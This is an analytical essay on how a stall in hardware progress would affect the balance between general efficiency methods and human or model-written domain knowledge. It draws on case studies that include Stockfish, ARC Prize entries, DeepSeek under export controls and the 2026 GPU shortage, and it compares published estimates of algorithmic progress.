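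In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) used a language model to write text patterns that find personal information in court decisions. Writing the patterns took about 12 minutes and fewer than 20 calls to the model. They process a passage in 0.6 milliseconds, while prompting the model takes about 1.5 seconds, so the time saved exceeds the writing time after about 480 passages. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) describes the same advantage for rules that judge company founders, where the model's cost is the same for 1,000 founders as for 100,000.

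The patterns beat the model at finding dates, quantities and case numbers, which have a regular form, but did worse on names, organisations and places. On full court decisions, the patterns found 72% of the items that people had marked, compared with 92% for a network fine-tuned on about a thousand such decisions. Because the model learned from passages that people had labelled, Brooks's point about labels applies here too.

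Brooks could also argue that some of the model's own knowledge came from human researchers. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite a heuristic meant to work in any domain, and tested each version. The best one solved 368 of 720 unseen tasks, against 352 for the best of 19 existing heuristics. It came from one of 18 runs, which cost $16 to $33 each on average. But it was a variant of FF, a heuristic published in 2001. Nobody had shown FF to the models in that run, so they must have memorised it.

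That knowledge came from people, so in this sense the sleight of hand has happened again. But nobody had to pay the inventors of FF a second time, and whether a project is worthwhile depends on the cost of new human work. The models did worse on things that people had rarely written about. For example, the planner's programming interface hardly appears in public text, and about a fifth of the programs failed on the first attempt.

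A model may also write domain rules that turn out not to matter. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), a language model wrote programs that generate practice data for training another model. When the researchers hid the goal of solving block-stacking problems from the rule-writing model, none of the 298 rules it added were about planning. The trained model still solved 19.6% of the problems, compared with 21.6% when the rule-writing model had been told the goal, a difference that could easily be chance. Much of what helped was general structure, such as nesting and keeping track of a changing state.

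### Knowledge from a model, an expert or neither

*Curriculum-Guided Acquisition of Hierarchical Task Knowledge from LLM-Generated Experience* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2026) compares a language model and an expert as sources of knowledge for the same planner. The planner breaks tasks into smaller ones. To send a parcel to another city, for example, it plans a truck journey to the airport, a flight and another truck journey. When it has no method for breaking up a task, it queries a language model, checks the answer against formal descriptions of the tasks, and stores what works.

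In the model-taught version, a language model solved tiny random problems. A program then checked the solutions, split them into subtasks and ordered the subtasks from simple to complex for the planner to learn from. In the expert-taught version, a person supplied a small set of practice problems that covered everything the planner needed. The untaught version started the test with nothing stored but could still ask the language model during it, so it represented learning on demand rather than having no source of knowledge.

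The untaught planner failed on medium and large problems in two of the four domains because it reached its limit on the number of prompts. The model's suggestions often looked sensible for the task at hand but later led to dead ends, so the planner had to backtrack and prompt the model again. The model-taught planner had learned most of what it needed from the tiny problems and could use it on problems up to about 39 times as large, measured by the number of facts needed to describe them. The expert-taught planner never had to prompt the model during the test.

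In the two easier domains, the model-taught planner used more tokens overall than the untaught one because its total included the tokens used on practice problems. Xu and Muñoz-Avila counted tokens but not the expert's hours, so their results don't show whether the model or the expert was cheaper.

The untaught planner succeeded on parcel-delivery problems but failed in a domain called Mystery, which has the same logic but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones. The language model was apparently relying on what people have written about trucks and airports. This is another sign that language models supply human knowledge and are less useful where little of it has been written down.

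### A lower price for domain knowledge

In the 1980s, engineers expected to get only five to ten rules a day from each expert they interviewed, according to Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) in *What Should an LLM Know?*. At that rate, 1,000 rules would take one expert 100 to 200 working days. Srinivasan and Menzies instead asked a language model for rules about configuring software such as databases, and then for settings that followed those rules. The model calls cost half a cent per trial.

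The rules helped only when combined with a check by the model or by human experts. With 24 measurements per trial, unchecked rules did no better than asking the model for good settings directly. When the model checked each proposed setting against its own rules, the method was among the best on 44 of 49 problems. When human experts corrected the rules, it was among the best on 7 of 8, but EZR, a simple search method that uses no language model, did as well. The rules may therefore have added little on those 8 problems, even though they were cheap.

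Other tests also suggest that models can't yet replace experts everywhere. In *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), security experts found that model-written rules for detecting network intrusions were valid in form but only partly usable, because they weren't specific enough and sometimes included invented details. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) tested rules for rewriting formulas into equivalent ones by comparing them with expert-written sets. The best model-written set did better than an established search method in two areas but worse in trigonometry, and the model and the search method each found rules that the other missed.

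Even with the cost of checking included, cheaper domain programs change which domains a stall would affect. Suppose a domain program cuts the computing cost of a fixed workload by 90% for five years, and experts charge $1 million to build and maintain it. If hardware price-performance grows 49% a year, the program pays for itself only if the domain's computing bill starts above about $420,000 a year. In a complete stall, the threshold is about $220,000. If a model writes the program and the whole job, including human checks, costs $10,000, the thresholds fall to about $4,200 and $2,200. The stall still roughly halves the threshold, but it now affects domains with computing bills a hundred times smaller, and there are probably far more of those.

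A stall wouldn't prevent any of this, because existing models could keep writing programs without better chips. Efficiency engineering would help, since making a general model cheaper to run also lowers the cost of having it write rules. But many such programs are already worth their cost while hardware is improving, so their spread wouldn't be evidence of a stall.

### Who supplies the knowledge and how widely the work applies

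Efficiency engineering and knowledge engineering are still easy to tell apart at the extremes. Quantization contains no knowledge of any subject, and Deep Blue's rule about rooks is useless outside chess. Cases in between are harder to label because the labels combine two questions, who supplies the domain knowledge and how widely the work applies.

A widely useful method can produce narrow programs, such as model-written heuristics. Narrow knowledge can also help produce widely useful programs. *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) describes a search for faster kernels that its developers divided into stages based on how human experts do the job. That knowledge would not help in a search for better tax advice, but a faster kernel saves computation on tax questions and everything else.

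| Work | Who supplies knowledge of the domain | Where people can reuse the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization | Nobody | Almost any neural network |
| Deep Blue's features | Chess experts and engineers | Chess |
| Labelled road signs | The people who label them | Road signs |
| Procedure of Kim and colleagues | Mostly a larger model | Any application where the larger model is reliable |
| Patterns of Kovács and colleagues | A language model and people who label examples | Similar court decisions |
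| Expert-guided kernel search | Kernel engineers | The search for other kernels, and the kernels for any subject |

A hardware stall would favor narrow programs for any task that is regular and common enough, whether experts or models write them. It gives much less reason to expect experts to return to writing rules, because a model can often supply published knowledge for a few dollars. Experts would keep their advantage where the knowledge isn't written down, or where a wrong rule could do serious harm and someone has to catch it.

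## What people built when computing power was fixed or scarce

Hardware progress has never stalled for long, but people have often had to build AI with little computation. Chess programmers write for ordinary processors, some contests give every entrant the same small computing budget, export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies, and in early 2026 a shortage raised the price of renting chips everywhere. In each case, developers had to decide whether to spend their time making general methods more efficient or building in human knowledge.

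### Chess on an ordinary processor

Volunteers develop Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on the main processor of a laptop or phone. It chooses a move by searching possible continuations and scoring, or evaluating, each position it reaches. Time spent evaluating one position leaves less for searching others, so a more accurate evaluation method can still lose games if it is too slow.

For years, Stockfish calculated this score from chess concepts that experts had written into it, much as Deep Blue did. In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added a small neural network that could do the same job, and tested the two versions against each other in 60,000 games. Each side had 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move. The network came out about 93 points ahead on the Elo scale, the usual rating scale in chess. A player with a lead of *d* points should score

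*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. A 93-point lead therefore means scoring 63%, where equal players would score 50%. In another 40,000 games, the developers doubled the time and gave each version eight processor threads instead of one. With roughly 16 times as much computation, the network led by 89 points. So the expert-written evaluation was hardly more competitive on the small budget than on the large one, although a small budget is where built-in knowledge ought to help most.

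The network is cheap because a chess move changes very little. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square, and each input has its own list of learned weights. The first layer adds up the lists for all the pieces on the board. With 256 numbers in each list and 30 pieces, that takes 7,680 additions. But when a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program can correct the old total:

new total = old total − weights for knight on g1 + weights for knight on f3

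This takes 512 operations, a fifteenth of the work. King moves take more because the inputs also depend on where the king stands. The later layers are small enough to recompute for every position. Programmers of shogi engines invented the method, so it isn't limited to chess, but it needs a game in which each move leaves most of the board unchanged.

The network learned from millions of positions that a program had evaluated by searching ahead. At first that program was Stockfish with its expert-written evaluation, so the experts' rules helped train the network that replaced them.

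Stockfish's developers kept the old evaluation for another three years, hoping it would lead to new inputs for the network or improvements to the search. It didn't, and they deleted it in July 2023. In their change note, reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), they described it as "probably the best of its class" but no longer worth maintaining. The old evaluation made up about a quarter of the program's code, and deleting it weakened the program by roughly 2 Elo points.

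By the time the chess program Stockfish dropped its expert-written evaluation, it used that code only when one side was far ahead, where a quick, rough score was good enough. Built-in knowledge saved time in those positions until version 16.1, the first release without the old code, when the developers added a second network to evaluate them quickly.

Human knowledge of chess has since come back in another form. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added "Threat Inputs" to its network, which mark the pieces that are under threat. A larger network could work this out from the positions of the pieces, but it would have to do so for every position in the search, and on the fastest machines Stockfish searches more than 500 million positions a second. The developers report a gain of up to 46 Elo points over version 17, but they also improved the search and the training, so only part of the gain comes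 from the threat inputs. These inputs contain less human judgment than Deep Blue's features did, because the network learns in training how much a threat is worth.

In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, Breunig presents Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton's argument. Leela Chess Zero, a rival program, learned chess from little more than the rules by playing itself on an enormous scale. Stockfish's developers borrowed the idea of a learned evaluation, trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best, and put it inside their existing search. Stockfish then overtook Leela. Breunig concludes that learned methods work better inside rules based on human knowledge, and that adding computation is often neither practical nor optimal.

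This is good evidence against the idea that the biggest network always wins, but much weaker evidence against Sutton, who named search and learning as the two methods that make the best use of computation. Stockfish gained its 93 points by replacing human judgment with learning, and it still relies on searching a huge number of positions. Breunig says the program's human creators had limited its understanding of those positions.

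Breunig's argument is stronger on search. The basic search method works for many two-player games, but people have added rules about which chess moves to examine more deeply and which to skip, and have tested them over many years. Those rules are knowledge engineering, and chess programs still use them. So when computing power is limited, the best chess program combines human-written search rules with a learned evaluation of positions. Learning replaced the experts' scoring of positions, which is the part most like a system of rules written by tax lawyers or doctors.

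Computing power was limited only during play, though, and the developers had plenty of donated computing power for their experiments. The 60,000 test games would have taken more than 500 hours on a single processor core if each player had made 60 moves per game and used all the available time.

### Contests with a fixed budget

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest in solving visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with red, and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people could solve all the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 set without training. Entrants submit their programs to Kaggle, a website for data science contests, which runs them all on hidden puzzles under the same limits.

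Hand-built systems did well at first. The winner of the 2020 contest searched through combinations of grid operations that a person had written, and solved about a fifth of the puzzles in an earlier set. But by 2025 the leading entry was a fine-tuned language model. NVARC, a team from Nvidia, used a model with 4 billion weights, small by current standards, and scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, beating far larger and more expensive models.

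In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger then tested how far a system could get without a neural network. Their program looks for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the example grids. It starts with many candidate programs, changes them repeatedly and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on concepts that people seem to have from early childhood, guide the search. The program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 30 seconds of processor time each, at a cost of $0.000035, over 5,000 times less than NVARC's.

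It could get through all 240 of the contest's hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which left almost the whole budget for NVARC's model. Together they scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, about 7.5 percentage points more than NVARC had scored alone. This is the best result for built-in knowledge in these contests, because such a large gain took almost no computation. Even so, Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

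Small networks trained from scratch have improved quickly too. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer for an hour and a half on one gaming chip. It solved 44% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2, about half as many as the hand-built program. Later in 2026, another such network, with 76 million weights, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

| System | What it starts with | ARC-AGI-2 score |
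| --- | --- | --- |
| Vakde's transformer | Puzzle examples only | 7% |
| Case and Danger's program | Hand-written pattern-matchers and a search | 13.33% |
| NVARC | A trained language model with 4 billion weights | 24.03% |
| NVARC with Case and Danger's program | Both of the above | 31.53% |
| 76-million-weight network | No earlier training | 35.69% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so small differences between them mean little.

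All of them are far below the best result of 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. Even if Kaggle's machines improved somewhat, most of the rise from 24% in one year must have come from better methods and better starting models. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and to adapting systems to each puzzle while they solve it. Symbolic reasoning can mean rules that people wrote or programs that a model wrote, so Chen's score alone isn't evidence for either kind of engineering.

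The same year's contest on ARC-AGI-3 is easier to interpret. Its puzzles are small video games with no stated rules or goals. Halfway through the contest, according to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs was in first place with a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. This method is general, since a model can write Python about almost anything. Tufa Labs went on to win with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September at a cost of $26,000. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 81.2% in the organisers' standard setup. The comparison is rough because the contest used different hidden games, but it shows that a high score was possible on a small budget.

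The Kaggle limit covers only the final run. A run of 240 puzzles at 20 cents each costs $48, and entrants made 15,154 submissions in 2025. If every submission had cost that much, the contest would have cost about $730,000 to run, not counting the experiments people did at home.

In the BabyLM challenge, entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by early adolescence. Many entrants in the first round, in 2023, tried ideas from how children learn, such as putting simple sentences before difficult ones. The organisers found that this mostly didn't work. The winning entry improved the transformer's design instead. The 2024 winner combined two general training methods, predicting the next word and filling in missing words.

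The BabyLM contest is less informative about scarce computation, because teams had little text but could train on it many times. In 2024 the organisers found that entries using more computation generally scored higher, and they later limited the number of passes through the text. Still, if knowledge of how children learn were a good substitute for more text, a contest with so little text should have shown it.

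### Chinese labs under export controls

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that was still good at arithmetic but slower at exchanging data with other chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

Much of their work was on those connections. V3 is a mixture of experts, and its router could send each token to experts on at most four machines, which limited the traffic between machines. The engineers also reserved 20 of the 132 processors on each chip for moving data, and did most of the matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) singles out three other contributions, which also improved efficiency: a compressed form of attention, improvements to the mixture of experts, and training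 the model to predict several tokens ahead.

Epoch AI puts V3's training computation at a tenth of what Meta had used for Llama 3, the next best open model. The published sizes of the two models show where the saving came from. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The largest Llama 3 uses 405 billion and trained on about 15.6 trillion. At six operations per active weight per token, this gives

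V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Almost all of the difference comes from the number of active weights. Meta chose a dense network because dense networks are easier to train reliably, so the tenfold gap partly reflects Meta's caution. Epoch AI's general rate of progress, a threefold saving each year, would account for a factor of only about 1.6 over the five months between the two models.

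It isn't clear how much of this the export controls caused. Researchers were using mixtures of experts and low-precision numbers long before the controls, and companies with plenty of chips use them too. The limit of four machines per token is better evidence that scarcity mattered, because it addresses the H800's specific weakness. The controls probably affected how hard DeepSeek's engineers worked on efficiency and which bottlenecks they tackled more than the general direction of their research.

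The 2026 reports on DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 show both companies continuing to make their models larger and more sparse. DeepSeek-V3 used 5.5% of its weights for each token, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 3.1%. Neither company replaced its general model with hand-built systems for separate subjects, and DeepSeek used its specialist models only as teachers for one general model.

Their approach has kept them close to the leaders. Harold Byun, who runs the startup BlueRock, told Reuters in mid-2026 that open models had gone from more than a year behind to about four months, as Inside Retail reported. Epoch AI's average gap for 2026 is also four months. These figures cover open models in general, but most of the strongest ones are Chinese.

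A lag measured in months is hard to interpret because it depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Suppose that each year the leaders use four times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient, so their effective compute grows 12-fold. They would then have 2.3 times as much effective compute as a lab four months behind. If their computation stopped growing and only their methods improved, the same 2.3-fold gap would take nine months to close. A lab could therefore seem to fall further behind in a stall even though its gap in effective compute hadn't grown.

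Companies that wanted to sell a broad model but couldn't buy the best chips fairly clearly chose to make general learners cheaper rather than build in human knowledge. They did so partly because of their market, so a Chinese weather service with the same shortage might have chosen differently.

### Dearer chips in 2026

Most customers of AI companies faced no such controls, but their costs rose too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. After this 38% increase, a dollar bought 28% less time on the same chip. Many people had expected the price to fall because the newer Blackwell chips did the same work more cheaply.

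The immediate cause was demand from the rapid spread of image and video generation and of coding agents, which can call a model hundreds of times for a single request. Memory prices also rose steeply, and server makers raised their prices even more. SemiAnalysis says some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new installations. By March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

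Better chips were still arriving, so this wasn't a hardware stall. Amazon began shipping Trainium3 at the start of 2026 and says it offers 30 to 40% better price-performance than Trainium2. But a company limited to H100s got less computation for its money than a year earlier, and its reaction gives some idea of how people might behave in a stall.

Many companies also spent more because their employees used AI more. According to Fortune (2026), Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and another company reportedly spent half a billion dollars in one month after failing to limit its employees' use. AI companies were also replacing flat subscriptions with charges for each token. Inside Retail reports that the price of a token was falling, but the cost of completing a task was rising because tasks took more steps and more text. The higher bills therefore reflect scarcity, heavier use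 and changes in pricing.

Customers couldn't rewrite the kernels of a model they rented, but they could stop using an expensive model for easy work. *Routing* sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Inside Retail cites prices from a Citi note of as little as 18 cents per million tokens for Chinese open models and an average of $4 for top models. If a company sent 80% of its tokens to an 18-cent model and the rest to a $4 one, its average price would be

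0.8 × $0.18 + 0.2 × $4 = $0.94,

a saving of 76%. If the cheap model failed on a tenth of its work and the expensive one had to redo it, the average would be $1.26 and the saving 68%. Routing therefore tolerates quite a few mistakes, provided that someone or something notices them.

Customers quickly switched to cheaper models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch models, open models' share of tokens processed rose from 34% in January to 65% in June. People go to OpenRouter partly to find cheap models, so the change was probably smaller elsewhere. TechCentral.ie's *Companies balk at soaring AI bills* (2026), an AFP report, describes companies dividing large tasks into steps and giving each step to the cheapest model that could do it. One consultant quoted there said the price could fall from $15 per million tokens to about 5 cents, a factor of 300.

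The AFP report also mentions companies that switched to smaller models made for industries such as finance or real estate. A supplier can reuse the same fine-tuning procedure for any industry, so this switch doesn't clearly favour specialisation. According to The Decoder's *Amazon engineers are reportedly distilling Anthropic models to cut costs*, which cites The Information, some Amazon engineers similarly distilled Anthropic's Claude into smaller models for internal use.

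Amazon's voice assistant Alexa+ is the most detailed example. Business Insider obtained internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026 about Amazon's plans to cut the assistant's costs, and *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (TechNews, 2026) summarises its reporting. Business Insider reported that Amazon expected to spend about $1.7 billion on cloud computing for Alexa+ in 2026, nearly three times as much as the year before, and that the cost per monthly user was about 60% above target.

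Amazon planned to send more requests to its own models instead of Claude, reuse stored answers to common questions (caching), remove unnecessary model calls, and handle predictable requests with ordinary software. It expected these changes to more than quadruple the number of requests each unit of computing capacity could handle. A fourfold improvement would save 75% if use stayed the same, and the cost target required a saving of only 37.5%. With that improvement, Amazon could have met its target even if each user made 2.5 times as many requests.

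Accounts conflict on how much Amazon relied on Claude at first, so it is hard to say how far it moved away. In February 2025, CNBC's sources said Claude was answering most of the questions customers asked the new Alexa. Amazon called this false and said its own Nova models had handled over 70% of conversations in the previous four weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*.

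The ordinary software is the part of the plan that resembles knowledge engineering, because someone has to write down which commands turn on a light and what the program should do in response. If a language model needs 1,000 tokens to handle such a command, at $4 per million tokens, each command costs 0.4 cents and a billion commands cost $4 million. Ordinary code would cost almost nothing to run. The older Alexa already handled such commands without a large language model, which gave Amazon a head start. As the savings formula would suggest, Amazon kept hand-written code for common, regular requests, and most of the rest of its plan was to use general models more cheaply.

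But the shortage may have favored general methods because it came so quickly. A company can switch models in an afternoon, while experts might need a year to build a system for its insurance claims. Few companies would start such a project if they expected new chips to relieve the shortage within months. Some did expect it to last, since SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts for up to four years. But renting an old chip for longer is a much smaller commitment than rebuilding a product around expert knowledge.

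### Help from outside the limit

The people in these cases could also use computation done outside their own limits. Stockfish's current networks train on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Leela, whose training took far more computation than a laptop could provide. NVARC started with a finished language model, and the 20 cents per puzzle doesn't include the cost of training it. Amazon could learn from Claude, and DeepSeek could study the published research of richer rivals. OpenAI also said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

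If hardware stalled everywhere, the positions that Leela evaluated would remain available, existing chips could evaluate more, and a small company could still distill any model it had the right to use. But a lab that now gets a better teacher model every few months might have to find more of its improvements itself.

Chinese labs and ARC entrants might therefore progress more slowly in a worldwide stall than they have under their own limits. That doesn't mean experts would do better. The 76-million-weight ARC network didn't start from a large model, yet it outscored both the best hand-built program and the previous year's winner. In chess, the first networks learned from Stockfish's own searches and beat the expert-written evaluation before the developers had Leela's 100 billion positions to train on.

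## How far efficiency gains can go without better hardware

DeepSeek and Amazon found large savings when computing power was short, but both could expect better chips before long. In a long hardware stall, general methods would have to keep improving on much the same chips. Some techniques have hard limits, and engineers have already achieved a good part of the gains those limits allow. Estimates of how fast general methods improve range from 30% to 13-fold a year, mostly because they measure different things. Much of the measured progress may also depend on training runs getting bigger.

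### The room left in each technique

Better kernels and scheduling can raise a chip's *utilization*, the share of its peak speed that a program achieves, but only to 100%. The FlashAttention-4 kernel reaches 71% on Nvidia's B200, so a perfect kernel would be 1.4 times as fast. Whole training runs do worse, partly because chips wait for data from one another. DeepSeek-V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.788 million chip-hours, a figure that Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, sets beside 30.84 million for the largest Llama 3. If each chip can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, DeepSeek's utilization was

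3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.788 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 33%.

The same calculation for Llama 3 gives 34% utilization. DeepSeek did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, which its chips handle twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, so it was even further from its hardware's limit. Both training runs date from 2024. If training runs in 2026 have similar utilization, perfect utilization would make them about three times as fast, and matching FlashAttention-4's 71% would make them about twice as fast.

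Quantization cannot go below one bit per number, which allows only two possible values. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses 4.5 bits per weight, including the scale factors. In Nvidia's 4-bit training run, 16% of the linear layers stayed in 16 bits, so if the layers were equally large, the average was about 6.3 bits per weight. Models can use fewer bits once they are trained. For example, the model in Taalas's HC1 chip uses a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers.

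One-bit weights stored in blocks of 16 would take 1.5 bits each, because the scale factor adds half a bit per weight. Going from 4.5 bits to 1.5 would shrink the weights by a factor of three, slightly less than engineers achieved by going from 16 bits to 4.5. The last reductions are also likely to hurt accuracy the most. On a chip whose fastest circuits multiply 4-bit numbers, using fewer than 4 bits saves memory but doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

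Distillation has a less exact limit. A student mostly learns what its teacher can already do, though even a teacher weaker than the student can help somewhat. Some students have nearly caught up. Kim and colleagues' EvoCUA-8B, for example, ended up less than two percentage points behind a teacher four times its size. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to fit on one gaming chip were 6 to 12 months behind the best ones. If frontier models stopped improving, small models might match them within about a year, except in factual knowledge, and would then have little left to gain from distillation.

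Tripling utilization and cutting weights to 1.5 bits would together improve efficiency at most about ninefold, and neither is likely to happen in full. A ninefold gain would save a great deal of money for a company with a $40 billion computing bill. But if efficiency had to triple every year, it would provide only two years of improvement.

### Savings that come once

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes separates improvements to the learning algorithm itself from "optimizations", which adapt a model to particular hardware and a particular way of training. Optimizations include quantization, faster kernels and better ways to divide work among chips. Byrnes thinks they could make a careless first version of a system perhaps 20 times as efficient. Many months later, with the easy optimizations done, another threefold gain might remain.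 Byrnes doesn't believe optimizations could bring a tenfold gain every two years, which would compound to a thousandfold after six.

Engineers never run out of this work now because the hardware keeps changing. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, the larger cluster has trouble exchanging data, and utilization falls to 40%. Better programming then brings it back to 60%. The system is now 1.5 times as efficient, but the company has only recovered the utilization it lost by expanding. Multiplying the 1.5 by the growth in chips would count the same gain twice.

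Each new generation of chips now makes some old kernels useless. If hardware stalled, a good kernel would last for years, and engineers could get closer to the chips' performance limit. But they would also reach that limit sooner, since no new chip would raise it.

Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open language model. In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, one of its early language models, on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, which costs $73. The saving is roughly 600-fold, and Byrnes suggests that it might divide into

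6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600.

The last column below spreads each factor evenly over the seven years between the two models.

| Source of the saving | Factor | Yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 29% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 26% |
| Optimizations | 2.5 | 14% |
| Better training data | 8 | 35% |

The split is a guess that fits the total, and Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, presents it as a sanity check. If it is roughly right, a complete hardware stall would have removed only the factor of six. The other three factors multiply to 100, which is still quick progress at 93% a year.

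But the largest factor, better training data, may be hard to repeat. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat is trained on carefully selected educational pages. A developer can replace poor text with good text only once. Nanochat is also tiny, and Mohri and colleagues found that filtering text helps less as training budgets grow, so a frontier lab might gain much less than eightfold from the same change. Without the gain from better data, the yearly rate falls to 43%.

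### What the yearly rates measure

Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm alone have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate excludes the switch to the transformer and the later correction of a mistake in how developers sized their models. Mixtures of experts might account for two- or threefold of the estimated gain, five smaller changes together for less than 1.5-fold, and tricks that nobody has tested systematically for another twofold.

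Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a much faster rate. It uses the prediction errors, dates and sizes of 231 language models to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given error has halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. His estimate, which Byrnes quotes, includes both better model designs and better use of the hardware. At that rate, efficiency would improve about 16,000-fold in seven years. Byrnes finds that impossible to believe and attributes the figure partly to double counting. But Amodei may have meant only that progress was faster in 2025 than before, and he also knows Anthropic's unpublished methods, which Byrnes doesn't.

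Prices fall even faster. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware leaves a drop of about threefold a year, but the paper counts better data and distillation as algorithmic progress, so this figure covers far more than Byrnes's 30%. Byrnes accepts the figure and attributes most of it to distillation, since small models keep improving as the large models they are distilled from improve.

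The fastest rate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. For example, answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost 30 cents with OpenAI's o3 in early 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. These are market prices, so they also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

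The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. The 13-fold average therefore depends on a steady supply of new abilities whose prices have just begun to fall. If a hardware stall slowed the arrival of new abilities, a growing share of those on sale would be old, and the average would probably drop towards the slower rate even if nothing else changed.

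*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient at fixed tasks, one based on the price of running models and three based on training. The combined estimate is 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Byrnes | Training, from changes to the learning algorithm since the transformer | 1.3-fold |
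| Tadepalli | Fixed tasks, from four combined estimates | 2.5-fold |
| Epoch AI | Training to a fixed prediction error | 2.8-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a fixed score, apart from hardware and competition | 3-fold |
| Amodei | Training to a fixed ability, including better use of hardware | 4-fold |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of a fixed benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold |
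| Roodman and Bye | Lowest price of a fixed benchmark score | 13-fold |

Kimi K3's estimated efficiency gain over Kimi K2, released a year earlier, is 2.5-fold. This agrees with Tadepalli's figure and suggests that Byrnes's 30% is too low as an estimate of the total gain a lab can make in a year. However, the Kimi figure includes gains from better data and comes from the company that developed the models.

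All of these estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the training computation needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold a year, perhaps tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress probably comes from better data. All the rates come from years when hardware was improving and budgets were growing, so they aren't direct evidence of what would happen in a stall.

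### Gains that grow with the training run

Epoch AI's fast rate implies that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to try to account for that figure one improvement at a time. They measured each improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method needs only *C*/*f* of computation to match what an old method does with *C*, the gain is *f*.

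The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers put one old part back into a modern network and measured how much more computation it needed. In a transformer with 3.6 million weights, a better way to keep the network's numbers in a steady range cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. A better procedure for adjusting the weights cut it by a factor of 1.67, and a better way to represent word order cut it by a factor of 1.44. Other improvements cut it by factors of less than 1.2.

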